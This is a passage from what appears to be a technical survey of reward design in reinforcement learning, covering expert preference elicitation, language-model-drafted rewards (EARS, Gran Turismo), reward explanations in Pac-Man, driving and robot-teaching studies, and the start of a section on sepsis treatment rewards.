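Inverse reward design starts from an existing reward function, but an expert usually starts with a few sentences about what the system should do. Three recent methods turn such sentences into a reward function. They differ mainly in how much of the missing detail comes from the expert rather than a language model.

### From aims to measured quantities

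Shi and Knox explain their method by planning a car's route. As in the earlier example of safe and smooth driving, the expert keeps asking why each aim matters until only fundamental aims remain. Avoiding traffic and construction saves time, while avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes saves money. The practitioner can measure these two remaining aims as trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars.

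Penalizing travel time instead of entering traffic removes some of the shaping that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. With a penalty for entering traffic, a car could take a ten-minute detour to avoid a two-minute jam, which a time penalty would discourage.

If an aim has no good measure, Shi and Knox suggest splitting it into more concrete parts. If the measure isn't available during training, they suggest measuring one of its causes. If a system could exploit a measure, they suggest adding others, chosen so that the system can't raise them all without doing roughly what the expert wants.

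The resulting list is often too long and contains redundant attributes. Shi and Knox shorten it with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. Each quantity has a cost, such as the cost of measuring it, and the designer marks the ones the reward must cover. The reward covers a quantity if it includes that quantity or covers every quantity that directly affects it. A standard algorithm finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers everything marked.

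Suppose distance and congestion together determine trip duration and fuel use, and fuel use determines emissions. The designer wants to cover duration, fuel use and emissions. Measuring distance costs 1, congestion 2, duration 1, fuel use 4 and emissions 6.

- Including all three marked quantities costs 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.
- Including only duration and fuel use costs 5, because fuel use covers emissions.
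- Including only distance and congestion costs 3, and covers everything.

The algorithm picks distance and congestion. Leaving out emissions is harmless if they rise in step with fuel use, but replacing trip duration with its causes is a mistake, even if they predict it well. The final reward is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of distance and congestion equals trip duration, because the same congestion adds more time to a long route than to a short one. The reward would also penalise congestion again, even though the expert had replaced that aim with saving time.

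A missing arrow can cause a bigger problem. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, but the diagram can't contain loops, so they keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions. If nobody drew another arrow to collisions, the algorithm would treat trip time as covering them, and the reward might have no collision term at all. Shi and Knox assume that experts, or possibly software, can identify the causes.

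### Which weights one question rules out

With two terms left, the return for a trip is

return = −(a × minutes + b × dollars)

where a and b are positive weights. Doubling both leaves every ranking unchanged, so only their ratio matters. The ratio a / b is the value of a minute in dollars.

To find it, the expert compares two hypothetical trips. Route A takes 40 minutes and costs $2, and route B takes 30 minutes and costs $12. Suppose the expert prefers A. The reward agrees only if

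40a + 2b < 30a + 12b

which simplifies to a < b. This answer rules out all weights that value a minute at more than $1, or an hour at more than $60. If the expert had preferred B, it would have ruled out all weights that value an hour at less than $60.

Shi and Knox choose each question to cut the remaining set of weights roughly in half, whichever answer the expert gives. If both weights start between 0 and 1, the first three questions might be:

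| Question | Answer | Remaining values for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $10 to save 10 minutes? | No | $0 to $60 |
| Would you pay $10 to save 20 minutes? | Yes | $30 to $60 |
| Would you pay $15 to save 20 minutes? | No | $30 to $45 |

After ten questions, the range would be about 12 cents wide. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms.

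Because every question falls inside the remaining range, the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means a practitioner can't use contradictions to notice a mistake. Suppose the expert values an hour at $40 but misreads the second question and answers no. The range becomes $0 to $30, and later correct answers push the estimate towards $30, with no sign that anything is wrong. Repeating an early trade-off with different numbers would catch some of these errors.

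A weighted sum also gives a minute the same value on every trip. If an expert thinks saving time matters more on the way to the airport than on the way to the shops, the practitioner has to add another term to express this.

The paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments or tests with people, so nobody yet knows whether domain experts can draw a usable diagram or answer the questions reliably. Shi and Knox hope to combine the method with a language model that interviews the expert.

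### Replacing the interview with a written brief

Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write code for several reward functions, trains a policy on each, and gives the model the training statistics so that it can improve the best one. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* points out that this method requires a numerical measure of success, which may be as hard to design as the reward.

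Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to avoid both the measure and the training. Their method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), has three steps:

1. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed sequence of prompts, they list objectives people might have, drop any that the available data can't measure, and write code for the rest. They also guess the lowest and highest total that each quantity could reach over a run.
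2. A program draws imagined outcomes at random from these ranges and picks the most informative pair. The two outcomes differ in at most two quantities, which should make them easier to compare.
3. A person, or a language model that has read a written brief, chooses the better outcome. The program refits the weights and returns to the second step.

A pair of outcomes is informative if the weights that fit the earlier answers give different rankings for it. If some of those weights put the first outcome 3 points behind and others put it 5 points ahead, the answer will rule some of them out. If the weights put it anywhere from 1 to 10,000 points ahead, they all give the same ranking, so the answer can't help choose between them.

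The first step mattered in the insulin task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew outcomes from the raw data instead of the quantities that the models had designed, agreement with the target reward fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one target and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another.

### How EARS compares with direct prompting

The alternative is direct prompting, in which a language model reads the same brief and writes the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the two methods on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a fleet of automated cars on a highway. Each task had two hidden target rewards, and they used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely each new reward matched its target. The table gives results for five of the six targets when the brief was like one a careful stakeholder might write.

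| Hidden target | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, loose and steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: the patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: the cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Traffic: speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The sixth target adds a penalty for tightening pandemic rules when infections are low. EARS reached only 0.32 on it, even with a more detailed brief based on the target's code. All these figures are averages of three runs, and some are very uncertain. For example, the 0.27 for direct prompting on the patient's health has a standard error of 0.29.

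More detail in the brief didn't reliably improve direct prompting. On the patient's health, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no brief, 0.27 with the ordinary brief and 0.21 with the detailed one. Judging which of two outcomes fits a brief may be easier for the model than turning the brief into a formula.

EARS did worse than direct prompting on the traffic target that combined speed, safe gaps and smooth driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give no reason, but the wording of the brief may explain it. The brief describes the goal as "a sweet spot" between the three aims, without any numbers, and calls safety "the absolute baseline". Yet in the target, safe gaps have only a tenth of the weight of either other aim. A language model following the brief literally would probably penalise tailgating more heavily than the target does, and so would many people.

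The missing number can't be the whole explanation, though. The detailed brief states the one-tenth weight, and EARS still reached only 0.20, compared with 0.17 for direct prompting.

These scores measure agreement with the hidden target, not whether the target is a good one. The brief on treatment cost reads, "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive." Its target penalises a unit of insulin 2.5 times as much as a time step of low blood sugar. EARS scored 0.89 by reproducing those priorities, though many clinicians would surely object to them.

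No people took part in the experiments. A language model wrote the ordinary briefs from summaries of the target rewards, so those briefs were likely to mention everything that mattered. A real expert has no such summary and may forget something. A language model also played the stakeholder, and the preferences came from a model or from the target reward.

Collecting preferences from a person would take much longer. In the tests that used the target reward's preferences, EARS needed 1,000 comparisons when the answers were error-free and 2,000 when they contained errors. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 comparisons would take more than five and a half hours. Some of the imagined outcomes may also be impossible, such as a full hospital in an epidemic with no patients. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people can judge such outcomes sensibly.

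### A racing reward from one sentence

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* keeps the training but does without the numerical measure of success. The brief was deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round of the search has five steps:

1. A language model writes ten rewards, using the brief and a commented list of the game's variables.
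2. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the rewards with preferences from earlier rounds, and the best five go forward.
3. A separate driver trains on each of the five for a fifth of the usual time.
4. A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, compares every pair of drivers using footage and data from the game.
5. A person watches the best driver and writes comments for the next round.

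After four rounds, the researchers gave the final reward a full training run. They did ten such searches. A full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The 20 shorter runs in a search would take about 40 days one after another, but they can run in parallel.

The researchers compared the results with GT Sophy, a system that outraces top human players and uses a reward that experts had refined over time. Every driver started last in a field of 20. A driver counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than GT Sophy did in its worst results from five training runs.

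| Version | Valid drivers | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

This is a strong result for a one-sentence brief, but replacing the person's comments with a language model's reduced validity far more than cutting the number of rewards did. All the human comments came from one of the paper's authors, who knew how rewards affect training. A racing driver without that knowledge might give less useful comments.

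The validity test also covers less than the brief. A driver who forced a rival off the racing line without touching the other car would pass, although many people would call that poor sportsmanship.

The alignment filter probably contributed little, as the researchers acknowledge. It needs about 100 preferences, but each round produced only ten, so it had at most 30 even in the last round.

The vision-language model was more useful. Ten people who knew the game judged some of the same pairs of drivers. The model agreed with them 74 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. With video alone, the model's agreement fell to 63 percent, so it relied heavily on data from the game. These figures suggest that the model can stand in for a typical judge, but not necessarily for a particular expert, who may disagree with the other judges for good reasons.

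The researchers also sorted the terms in 200 of the generated rewards. All 200 covered collisions, track limits and progress, but 55 percent also rewarded driving near the centre of the track. That can keep a car off the best line, as it did in the 2018 racing game. A racing driver could have spotted this by reading a description of the terms.

The language model was better at choosing terms than at setting their weights. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all the rewards agree almost perfectly with one whose driver had beaten GT Sophy. They then adjusted the weights of two poor rewards and retrained drivers on them. One improved, while the other finished higher but collided more often. A designer starting from scratch has no successful reward to match, but could learn the weights from comparisons, as Muslimani and colleagues later did in the same game.

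The same process produced one car that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible, each from a one-sentence brief and a single search. People judged that both cars behaved as requested, but nobody could say whether they were as fast as they could be.

### Where the model has to guess

When a brief leaves something out, a language model fills the gap with what people usually want. This guess about the expert's intent will often be right for common requirements such as avoiding collisions, but the expert still has to check it.

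When a reward is drafted from a plain-language brief, a guess can easily be mistaken for part of the instruction. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Trained with a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Eureka receives only numbers from training, so it couldn't detect that the humanoid hadn't followed the instruction.

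Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model watch the humanoid and revise the reward. In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its chest. The model marked this as a fault and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so a push with the chest or only one hand received no reward for moving the package forward.

The instruction didn't mention hands. The model added them when it split the task into steps, then evaluated the humanoid against that addition. Most people would probably prefer a push with both hands, but someone who cared only about keeping the package safe might have accepted a push with the chest. The method has no step for asking the user which they prefer.

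Across four humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues' rewards scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's. Another language model gave these scores. Because two models can easily make the same assumption about what an instruction means, the scores are weaker evidence than ratings from the people whose instructions the system was meant to follow.

A short explanation from the user can remove some of the guesswork in designing a reward. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model as the reward function itself. The model read a description of what the user wanted and what the system had done, then judged whether the two matched, and its answer became the reward. One task was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The simulated users rejected offers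 below a set share of the money, which was 30 percent for some and 60 percent for others.

A rejected offer of 20 percent can fit more than one rule, so the example alone can't show which one the user follows. When Kwon and colleagues gave the model one example with a short explanation, it usually judged offers correctly. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of about 32 percent. In their pilot, ten people rated agents trained on their own objectives as significantly better aligned than agents trained on different ones.

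Experts may also care about the order in which a system does things. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to wash the vegetables before chopping them. A reward based only on the current state and action can't depend on that order unless the state records whether the robot has washed them. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write one reward for choosing the next subtask, which takes the previous subtask into account, and another for carrying it out. In their experiments, agents trained this way followed written instructions better than agents trained on a single reward. Somebody still has to supply the list of subtasks and a reward for completing the task.

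Better search doesn't remove the need for human input either. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges a language model's attempts in a tree so that the model can draw on many earlier rewards when it writes a new one. On 17 simulated control tasks, this produced better policies than earlier methods, including Eureka. But the search still ranks rewards by a measure that somebody has to supply, such as success rate or speed. Such a measure may be enough for a walking robot, but a clinician's brief seldom includes a single number that captures what the clinician wants.

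## Explaining what a reward favours: studies in Pac-Man, simulated driving and robot teaching

An expert can only object to a reward, whoever drafted it, after understanding what it favours. Reading the terms and weights is often not enough. Even practitioners often picked the worse of two food-and-water rewards when they compared them by eye. The alignment score helped them choose, with or without a plot of the disagreements, but it doesn't show why a reward ranks one run above another, so experts also need an explanation.

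### Ways to explain a reward

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide explanations into two groups. One group describes the reward itself:

- Full reward: every term and its weight.
- Subset: only the terms that matter most.
- Abstraction: several terms merged into a broader idea, such as jerk, hard braking and sharp steering merged into "comfort".

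The other group shows the behaviour that the reward leads to:

- Demonstrations: whole trajectories, such as the best and the worst under the reward.
- Policy summary: short clips of the moments when a wrong action would cost the most.
- Reward decomposition: an estimate of how much future reward each term will contribute after a given action.

Even with the full reward in front of them, people may not be able to work out what behaviour it produces. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent to play Pac-Man with 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for each ghost it ate. The agent mostly went for ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, although someone reading those point values would expect it to hunt ghosts.

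Watching behaviour doesn't show the reason for a choice. A car that slows down outside a school might be responding to the children, the speed limit or the car in front. Comparing the choice with an alternative can help. Someone might ask why the car didn't overtake, and learn that overtaking would have made some progress but added too much risk of a collision. Reward decomposition can supply this kind of answer.

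### Testing what people have understood

People can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the reward. Sanneman and Shah therefore propose four tests that don't rely on opinions. In these tests, people describe how the system makes decisions, pick the relevant terms from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, or produce the best trajectory themselves.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used two tests of this kind. In feature ranking, a person puts the terms in order of importance, and the researchers break the order down into comparisons between pairs of terms:

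feature ranking = comparisons found in both orders / comparisons found in either order

Suppose the true order is collisions, progress, comfort, and someone answers collisions, comfort, progress. Both orders put collisions above progress and above comfort, so they share two comparisons. They rank progress and comfort differently, which adds two more comparisons to the denominator, one from each order. The score is 2/4 = 0.5.

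The other test, best demonstration, asks the person for the trajectory they think is best and computes its return under the true reward:

best demonstration = 1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return)

If the best possible return is 10, the worst is −5 and the person's route earns 7, the score is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 version divided the route's return by the best return, which gives worse routes higher scores when returns are negative. In the grid world where every step gives −1, the best route returned −3 and a longer one −5. The older formula would give the longer route 1.67, compared with 1 for a perfect answer.

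A person can do well on one test and badly on the other. They may know which terms matter most but be unable to plan a route with them, or they may draw the right route despite misjudging the weights. The second can happen because the same route is best under many different weights. An expert who approves a reward after drawing the right route on one road could therefore be surprised by what the system does on another.

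### Splitting an estimate by reward term

Suppose a self-driving car is stuck behind a slow lorry and can either overtake or stay where it is. Its reward has terms for progress, comfort and collisions, with a penalty of 50 for a crash. Many learning algorithms estimate one number for each action, the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Reward decomposition estimates this separately for each term and adds up the results:

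Q(s, a) = Q_progress(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a) + Q_collisions(s, a)

Each Q is one term's expected return from taking action a in state s, including that term's weight. The split is exact because the return is a sum of these terms.

Suppose the car has a 10 percent chance of crashing if it overtakes and a 1 percent chance if it stays. Ignoring discounting, the collision term contributes −5 for overtaking and −0.5 for staying.

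| | Progress | Comfort | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 60 | −6 | −5 | 49 |
| Stay | 45 | −1 | −0.5 | 43.5 |
| Difference | +15 | −5 | −4.5 | +5.5 |

The totals show only that the car will overtake. The separate terms show that overtaking gains 15 points of progress but makes the ride rougher and raises the crash risk by 9 percentage points. A driving expert can object to that trade-off without knowing machine learning. The practitioner can then work out how much higher the collision penalty must be to match the expert's judgement. Without the collision term, overtaking scores 10 points higher than staying, so staying scores higher overall only if the penalty is above 10 / 0.09, or about 111.

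The car's choice depends on how much each term differs between the two actions, not on how large the term is. Progress is by far the largest entry in both rows, but if both actions earned 60 for it, progress would not affect the choice and the car would stay behind the lorry.

### Judging what an agent prefers

Septon and colleagues tested whether people without special training could use these estimates. They recruited 164 people online for a highway driving game and another 164 for Pac-Man. After removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they analysed results from 127 people for driving and 159 for Pac-Man.

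Participants saw several agents that the researchers had trained with different reward weights. One highway agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward terms, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

The researchers split the participants for each game into four groups. Two groups watched short videos of the agent, and the other two saw still images with bars showing the decomposed estimates. In each format, one group saw moments drawn at random from the agent's runs. The other saw a policy summary made by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments when the choice of action greatly affects the expected return.

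The bars significantly increased the share of correct answers in both games, even though the people who saw them had no video. The policy summaries helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people who did not see the bars. Adding a summary to the bars produced no significant overall gain in either game.

Septon and colleagues did find some benefit from the combination when an agent's preferences were close. These are the shares of correct answers for one such comparison in each game:

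| | Random videos | Summary videos | Random images with bars | Summary images with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: speeding up over changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man: blue ghosts over ordinary pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

Guessing among three possible answers would be correct about 33 percent of the time. Only the groups with bars did better than that in the highway game. No group did in Pac-Man, so the summary can't have helped much in practice. The Pac-Man bars also covered only the action the agent chose, so participants couldn't compare the terms across actions as they could in the highway game.

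Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well. They had determined each Pac-Man agent's preferences partly from the same estimates that the bars displayed. The highway bars had a more serious limitation for checking a reward, because they covered only speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right, and left out crashes. Every highway agent lost just 3 points for a crash, less than "Fast and Furious" earned for speeding up once, although a crash also ended the run. A participant could have answered every question correctly without noticing how small the crash penalty was.

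People's own ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the highway game, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all four groups, even though some groups gave more correct answers than others. In Pac-Man, people were about as satisfied with the summary videos as with the bars, though the bars led to better answers.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier experiment with 124 people, found less benefit from reward bars alone. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Their understanding improved significantly over a control group only when they had both reward bars and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the agent's decision. The study tested their wider understanding of how the agent worked, including their predictions of its actions. Bars alone may be enough to show people which terms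 an agent prioritises, but not to help them predict what it will do.

### Why a walking robot stood still

Practitioners can also use decomposition to find out why training is going badly. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added it to a standard algorithm for tasks where actions are continuous, such as how hard to drive a joint. They also introduced a measure called influence, which estimates how much the agent's next adjustment to its action would change if the designer removed one term. Because the terms add up, this simplifies to

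influence of a term = step size × slope of that term's estimate

The slope is how quickly the term's expected reward changes as the action changes. A term whose expected reward is large but nearly constant therefore has almost no influence, as with the equal progress scores in the overtaking example.

One test used a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. It was rewarded for moving forward and penalised for falling. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so early in training the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The robot's estimate of future reward for forward movement was close to zero, and in many runs it stood still.

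MacGlashan and colleagues multiplied the falling penalty by about 0.01 at the start and raised this weight to 1 during training, so the final reward was unchanged. Over ten runs, robots trained this way moved significantly further forward during the first 200,000 training updates than robots trained with the full penalty throughout. The schedule sped up learning, but the robot eventually learned to walk with the full penalty too. Knox and colleagues had suggested the same remedy for cars that learn to stay parked, but this experiment tested it in a much simpler setting than driving.

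A designer working by trial and error might have seen the robot standing still and cut the penalty permanently. The decomposition suggested that the penalty was hindering early exploration, which doesn't mean the penalty itself was wrong.

In the Lunar Lander task, the estimates revealed a fault outside the reward. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and nothing the agent observed changed during the wait, so the agent's estimate for landing stayed flat when it should have been rising. Adding a feature for the time since the craft stopped moving improved the estimate. Influence also showed that the shaping terms for position, angle and speed dominated decisions throughout training, which MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted as possible overreliance on shaping.

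However, the estimates can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the estimate for crashing was sometimes positive, even though crashing could only subtract points. An expert who saw that bar could easily conclude that the reward function gave points for crashing, when the error came from the learning process. The estimates also apply only to the current policy. If the practitioner in the overtaking example raises the penalty to 111 and retrains the car, it may learn to overtake more carefully, and all the numbers in the table will change.

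The highway and Pac-Man bars had another problem of this kind because they came from an older method. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this method estimates what each term would earn if the agent pursued only that term from then on. The newer method estimates what each term will earn under the policy the agent actually follows. The researchers did all the diagnosing themselves, so nobody yet knows whether other practitioners would draw the same conclusions from the same plots.

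### The cost of a fuller explanation

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations and found that direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity. Sanneman and Shah had expected descriptions of terms to work best for simple rewards and displays of behaviour for complicated ones. However, showing people all or nearly all of the reward increased their workload. Abstractions were the next most effective, and they were associated with lower workload for rewards with many terms.

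Sanneman, Tucker and Shah then measured this trade-off. They explained a reward by grouping situations and giving each group a single value. A grouping's complexity is how much information, in bits, it keeps about which situation is which. Its distortion is the average squared error from using the group's value in place of the true reward.

For example, take four squares with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1, all equally common:

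| Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.748 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.6 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.025 |
| 1 with −0.6, and 0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.725 |
| Each square separate | 2 bits | 0 |

Two well-chosen groups remove almost all of the error. Two badly chosen groups are just as complex and remove almost none of it.

The researchers used this difference to vary complexity and distortion separately. They showed people 5 × 5 grids with coloured groups of squares. Some groups followed the reward, and others followed only the rows or columns. In one grid the rewards were random, and in the other they fell smoothly with distance from the best square. Fifty-one people completed the survey, and the researchers excluded six. The table gives Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

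| | Random grid | Smooth grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 |

All of these were significant except the 0.23. People understood less when the groups distorted the reward more, and they generally found that finer groupings took more effort. When the researchers repeated the study with rewards for colours, distortion still predicted how well people ranked the features but not how well they planned a route. The researchers suspect this was because the display was more complicated.

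A practitioner could use such groupings to give a busy clinician a short explanation and a colleague a longer one. But merging terms hides differences within a group, which makes faults harder to find. For example, if hard braking and sharp steering are grouped as "comfort", nobody will see that one of them has the wrong sign.

### A robot that asks about the laptop

In all these studies, the explanation describes a reward that someone else has already set. A robot that learns its reward from a person can also explain which part of that reward is still unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or does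 care but was too busy with the cup to show it.

Their method works as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature, such as tilt or distance to the laptop, varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations in which somebody attended to the feature or ignored it.
3. Use a language model to drop features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a fork.
4. Name the feature that the person probably neglected, and ask for new demonstrations that focus on it.
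5. Learn the reward again from both sets.

For the second step, suppose the variation in laptop distance is six times as likely in the simulations that ignored the laptop as in those that accounted for it. If both possibilities were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the person neglected the laptop is 6/7, or about 86 percent.

The last step uses a formula much like the one in inverse reward design, but with a separate β for each feature:

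P(demonstration | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

The other symbols mean the same as before. A β of 0 for laptop distance means the demonstration gives no evidence about that feature's weight. The method sets this β low for the original demonstrations and high for the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. The researchers told them all four aims in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each participant responded to three kinds of request. In one, the robot just asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug the way it had learned. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

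| Request | Change in normalised reward | Workload (0 to 100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the learned reward on average, and it did significantly better than both alternatives. The gain was small, about 2 percent of the scale. Merker and colleagues had also predicted a lower workload and a clear preference for the explanation, but the results supported neither prediction. They note that people had to move the same arm through the same motion in every case.

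The improvement also depended on the separate β values. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, no better than those that followed the other two kinds of request. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three kinds, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but it means the explanation helped mainly with interpreting the demonstrations, and there is only weak evidence that it improved the demonstrations themselves.

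The explanation did change what people concentrated on. After receiving one, nearly everyone reported emphasising the feature it named. After watching the robot, people often misidentified what was wrong, and anyone who checks a reward by watching a policy could make the same mistake.

People could still misinterpret an explanation that named a feature. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people kept the mug as far away as possible. Others brought it closer than before, apparently to show a safe working distance. These demonstrations pushed the learned reward in opposite directions. The researchers also chose the feature named in the explanation, so it was always the right one, and the study with people didn't test the detection step.

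### Asking for a choice instead

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may not do much better the second time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, an October follow-up, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person preferred.

They made two changes to the usual way of asking such questions. First, they changed the robot's starting beliefs. The robot kept what it had learned from the demonstrations about the features people had shown well, assumed nothing about the neglected feature, and set the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. This made questions about the neglected feature the most informative. Second, they told the person which feature to focus on when answering.

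Another 12 people tried all four combinations of these changes, answering ten questions on each of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. This time explanations reduced workload, and people found the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. But they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they had no significant preference for the versions with explanations.

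Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm, at 3.8 out of 100 compared with 31.7 for the earlier participants. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved the learned reward over the first few questions, but focusing on a single feature made the reward worse again as more answers came in. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how much extra tilt is acceptable to gain more distance. One participant also said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but haven't tested when to do so.

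Like the first study, this one gave the robot the correct neglected feature and gave participants the aims, so it shows how well people can convey a reward someone else chose. An expert would also have to work out the right trade-off.

### Finding and repairing a fault

Most of these experiments test whether people understand a reward or can help a robot learn one. An expert checking a reward also has to notice that something is wrong, work out which part of the reward causes it, and say how to change it.

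The closest study to this is *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021). Its 13 participants, who were not experts in reinforcement learning, worked with a program that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* and failed at three points in a level. They could pause the game and ask why the program had taken an action, or why it hadn't taken another. The answer named the features that affected the choice, the program's goal and what would probably have happened otherwise. Participants then edited the explanation to suggest a better action and goal, and the program retrained itself for similar situations within about 30 seconds.

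Twelve of the 13 participants got the program through the level, and fixing the three bugs took about 25 minutes on average. Nine participants used only "why didn't" questions, which suggests that people want to compare the program's action with the one they had in mind. But eight participants had a background in computer science, and the study had no group without explanations. Some people might have fixed the program without them, just by watching it and suggesting better actions.

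Participants also repaired the policy but did not change the reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi believe that a misspecified reward caused two of the three bugs. If so, a new program trained on that reward could have the same bugs.

An explanation can also show how an agent could have avoided a failure. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) searched for sequences of actions that stay close to what the agent did but prevent the failure, such as a car slowing down slightly a few moments before a crash. Such a sequence shows what the agent should have done, but not why it did something else. The car may have failed to brake because the collision penalty was too small, because it had not learned enough, or because it couldn't see the other car.

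No published study appears to have tested whether an explanation leads a domain expert to find and repair a faulty reward function. The materials for such a study already exist. Researchers could give driving instructors the published roundabout reward, in which a moving car earns back the collision penalty in about a fifth of a second. They could explain the reward to half the instructors with decomposition bars and to the other half with a plain list of its terms, then count how many in each group notice the flawed penalty and set a better one.

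## Hospital treatment: turning clinical aims into numbers

Intensive care doctors agree that a patient should survive, but they often disagree about which dose makes survival more likely. They also can't let an untrained policy try out treatments on patients, so researchers train policies on the records of past patients. A faulty reward may go unnoticed until a doctor follows the policy's advice.

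Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors keep blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 percent of patients with septic shock, the severe form, die in hospital, and doctors still debate the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. A policy for sepsis sets both doses every few hours.

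### Why survival is hard to learn from

The obvious reward is +100 if the patient lives, −100 if the patient dies and 0 at every step before that. It measures what patients care about most. But a patient who spends three days in intensive care, with a decision every four hours, receives 18 pairs of doses, and the only feedback on all of them is a single number at the end. If the patient lives, mistaken doses get the same credit as good ones.

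Luck also plays a large part in patient outcomes. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very ill one may die despite excellent treatment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient's outcome as largely unknowable, even though treatment clearly matters on average.

Luck averages out only over a large number of patients. If 77.5 percent of patients survive on one dose and 78.5 percent on another, a randomised trial designed to the usual standards would need about 27,000 patients on each dose to detect the difference. Hospital records are less informative than a trial of the same size, because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients.

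### What a SOFA reward measures instead

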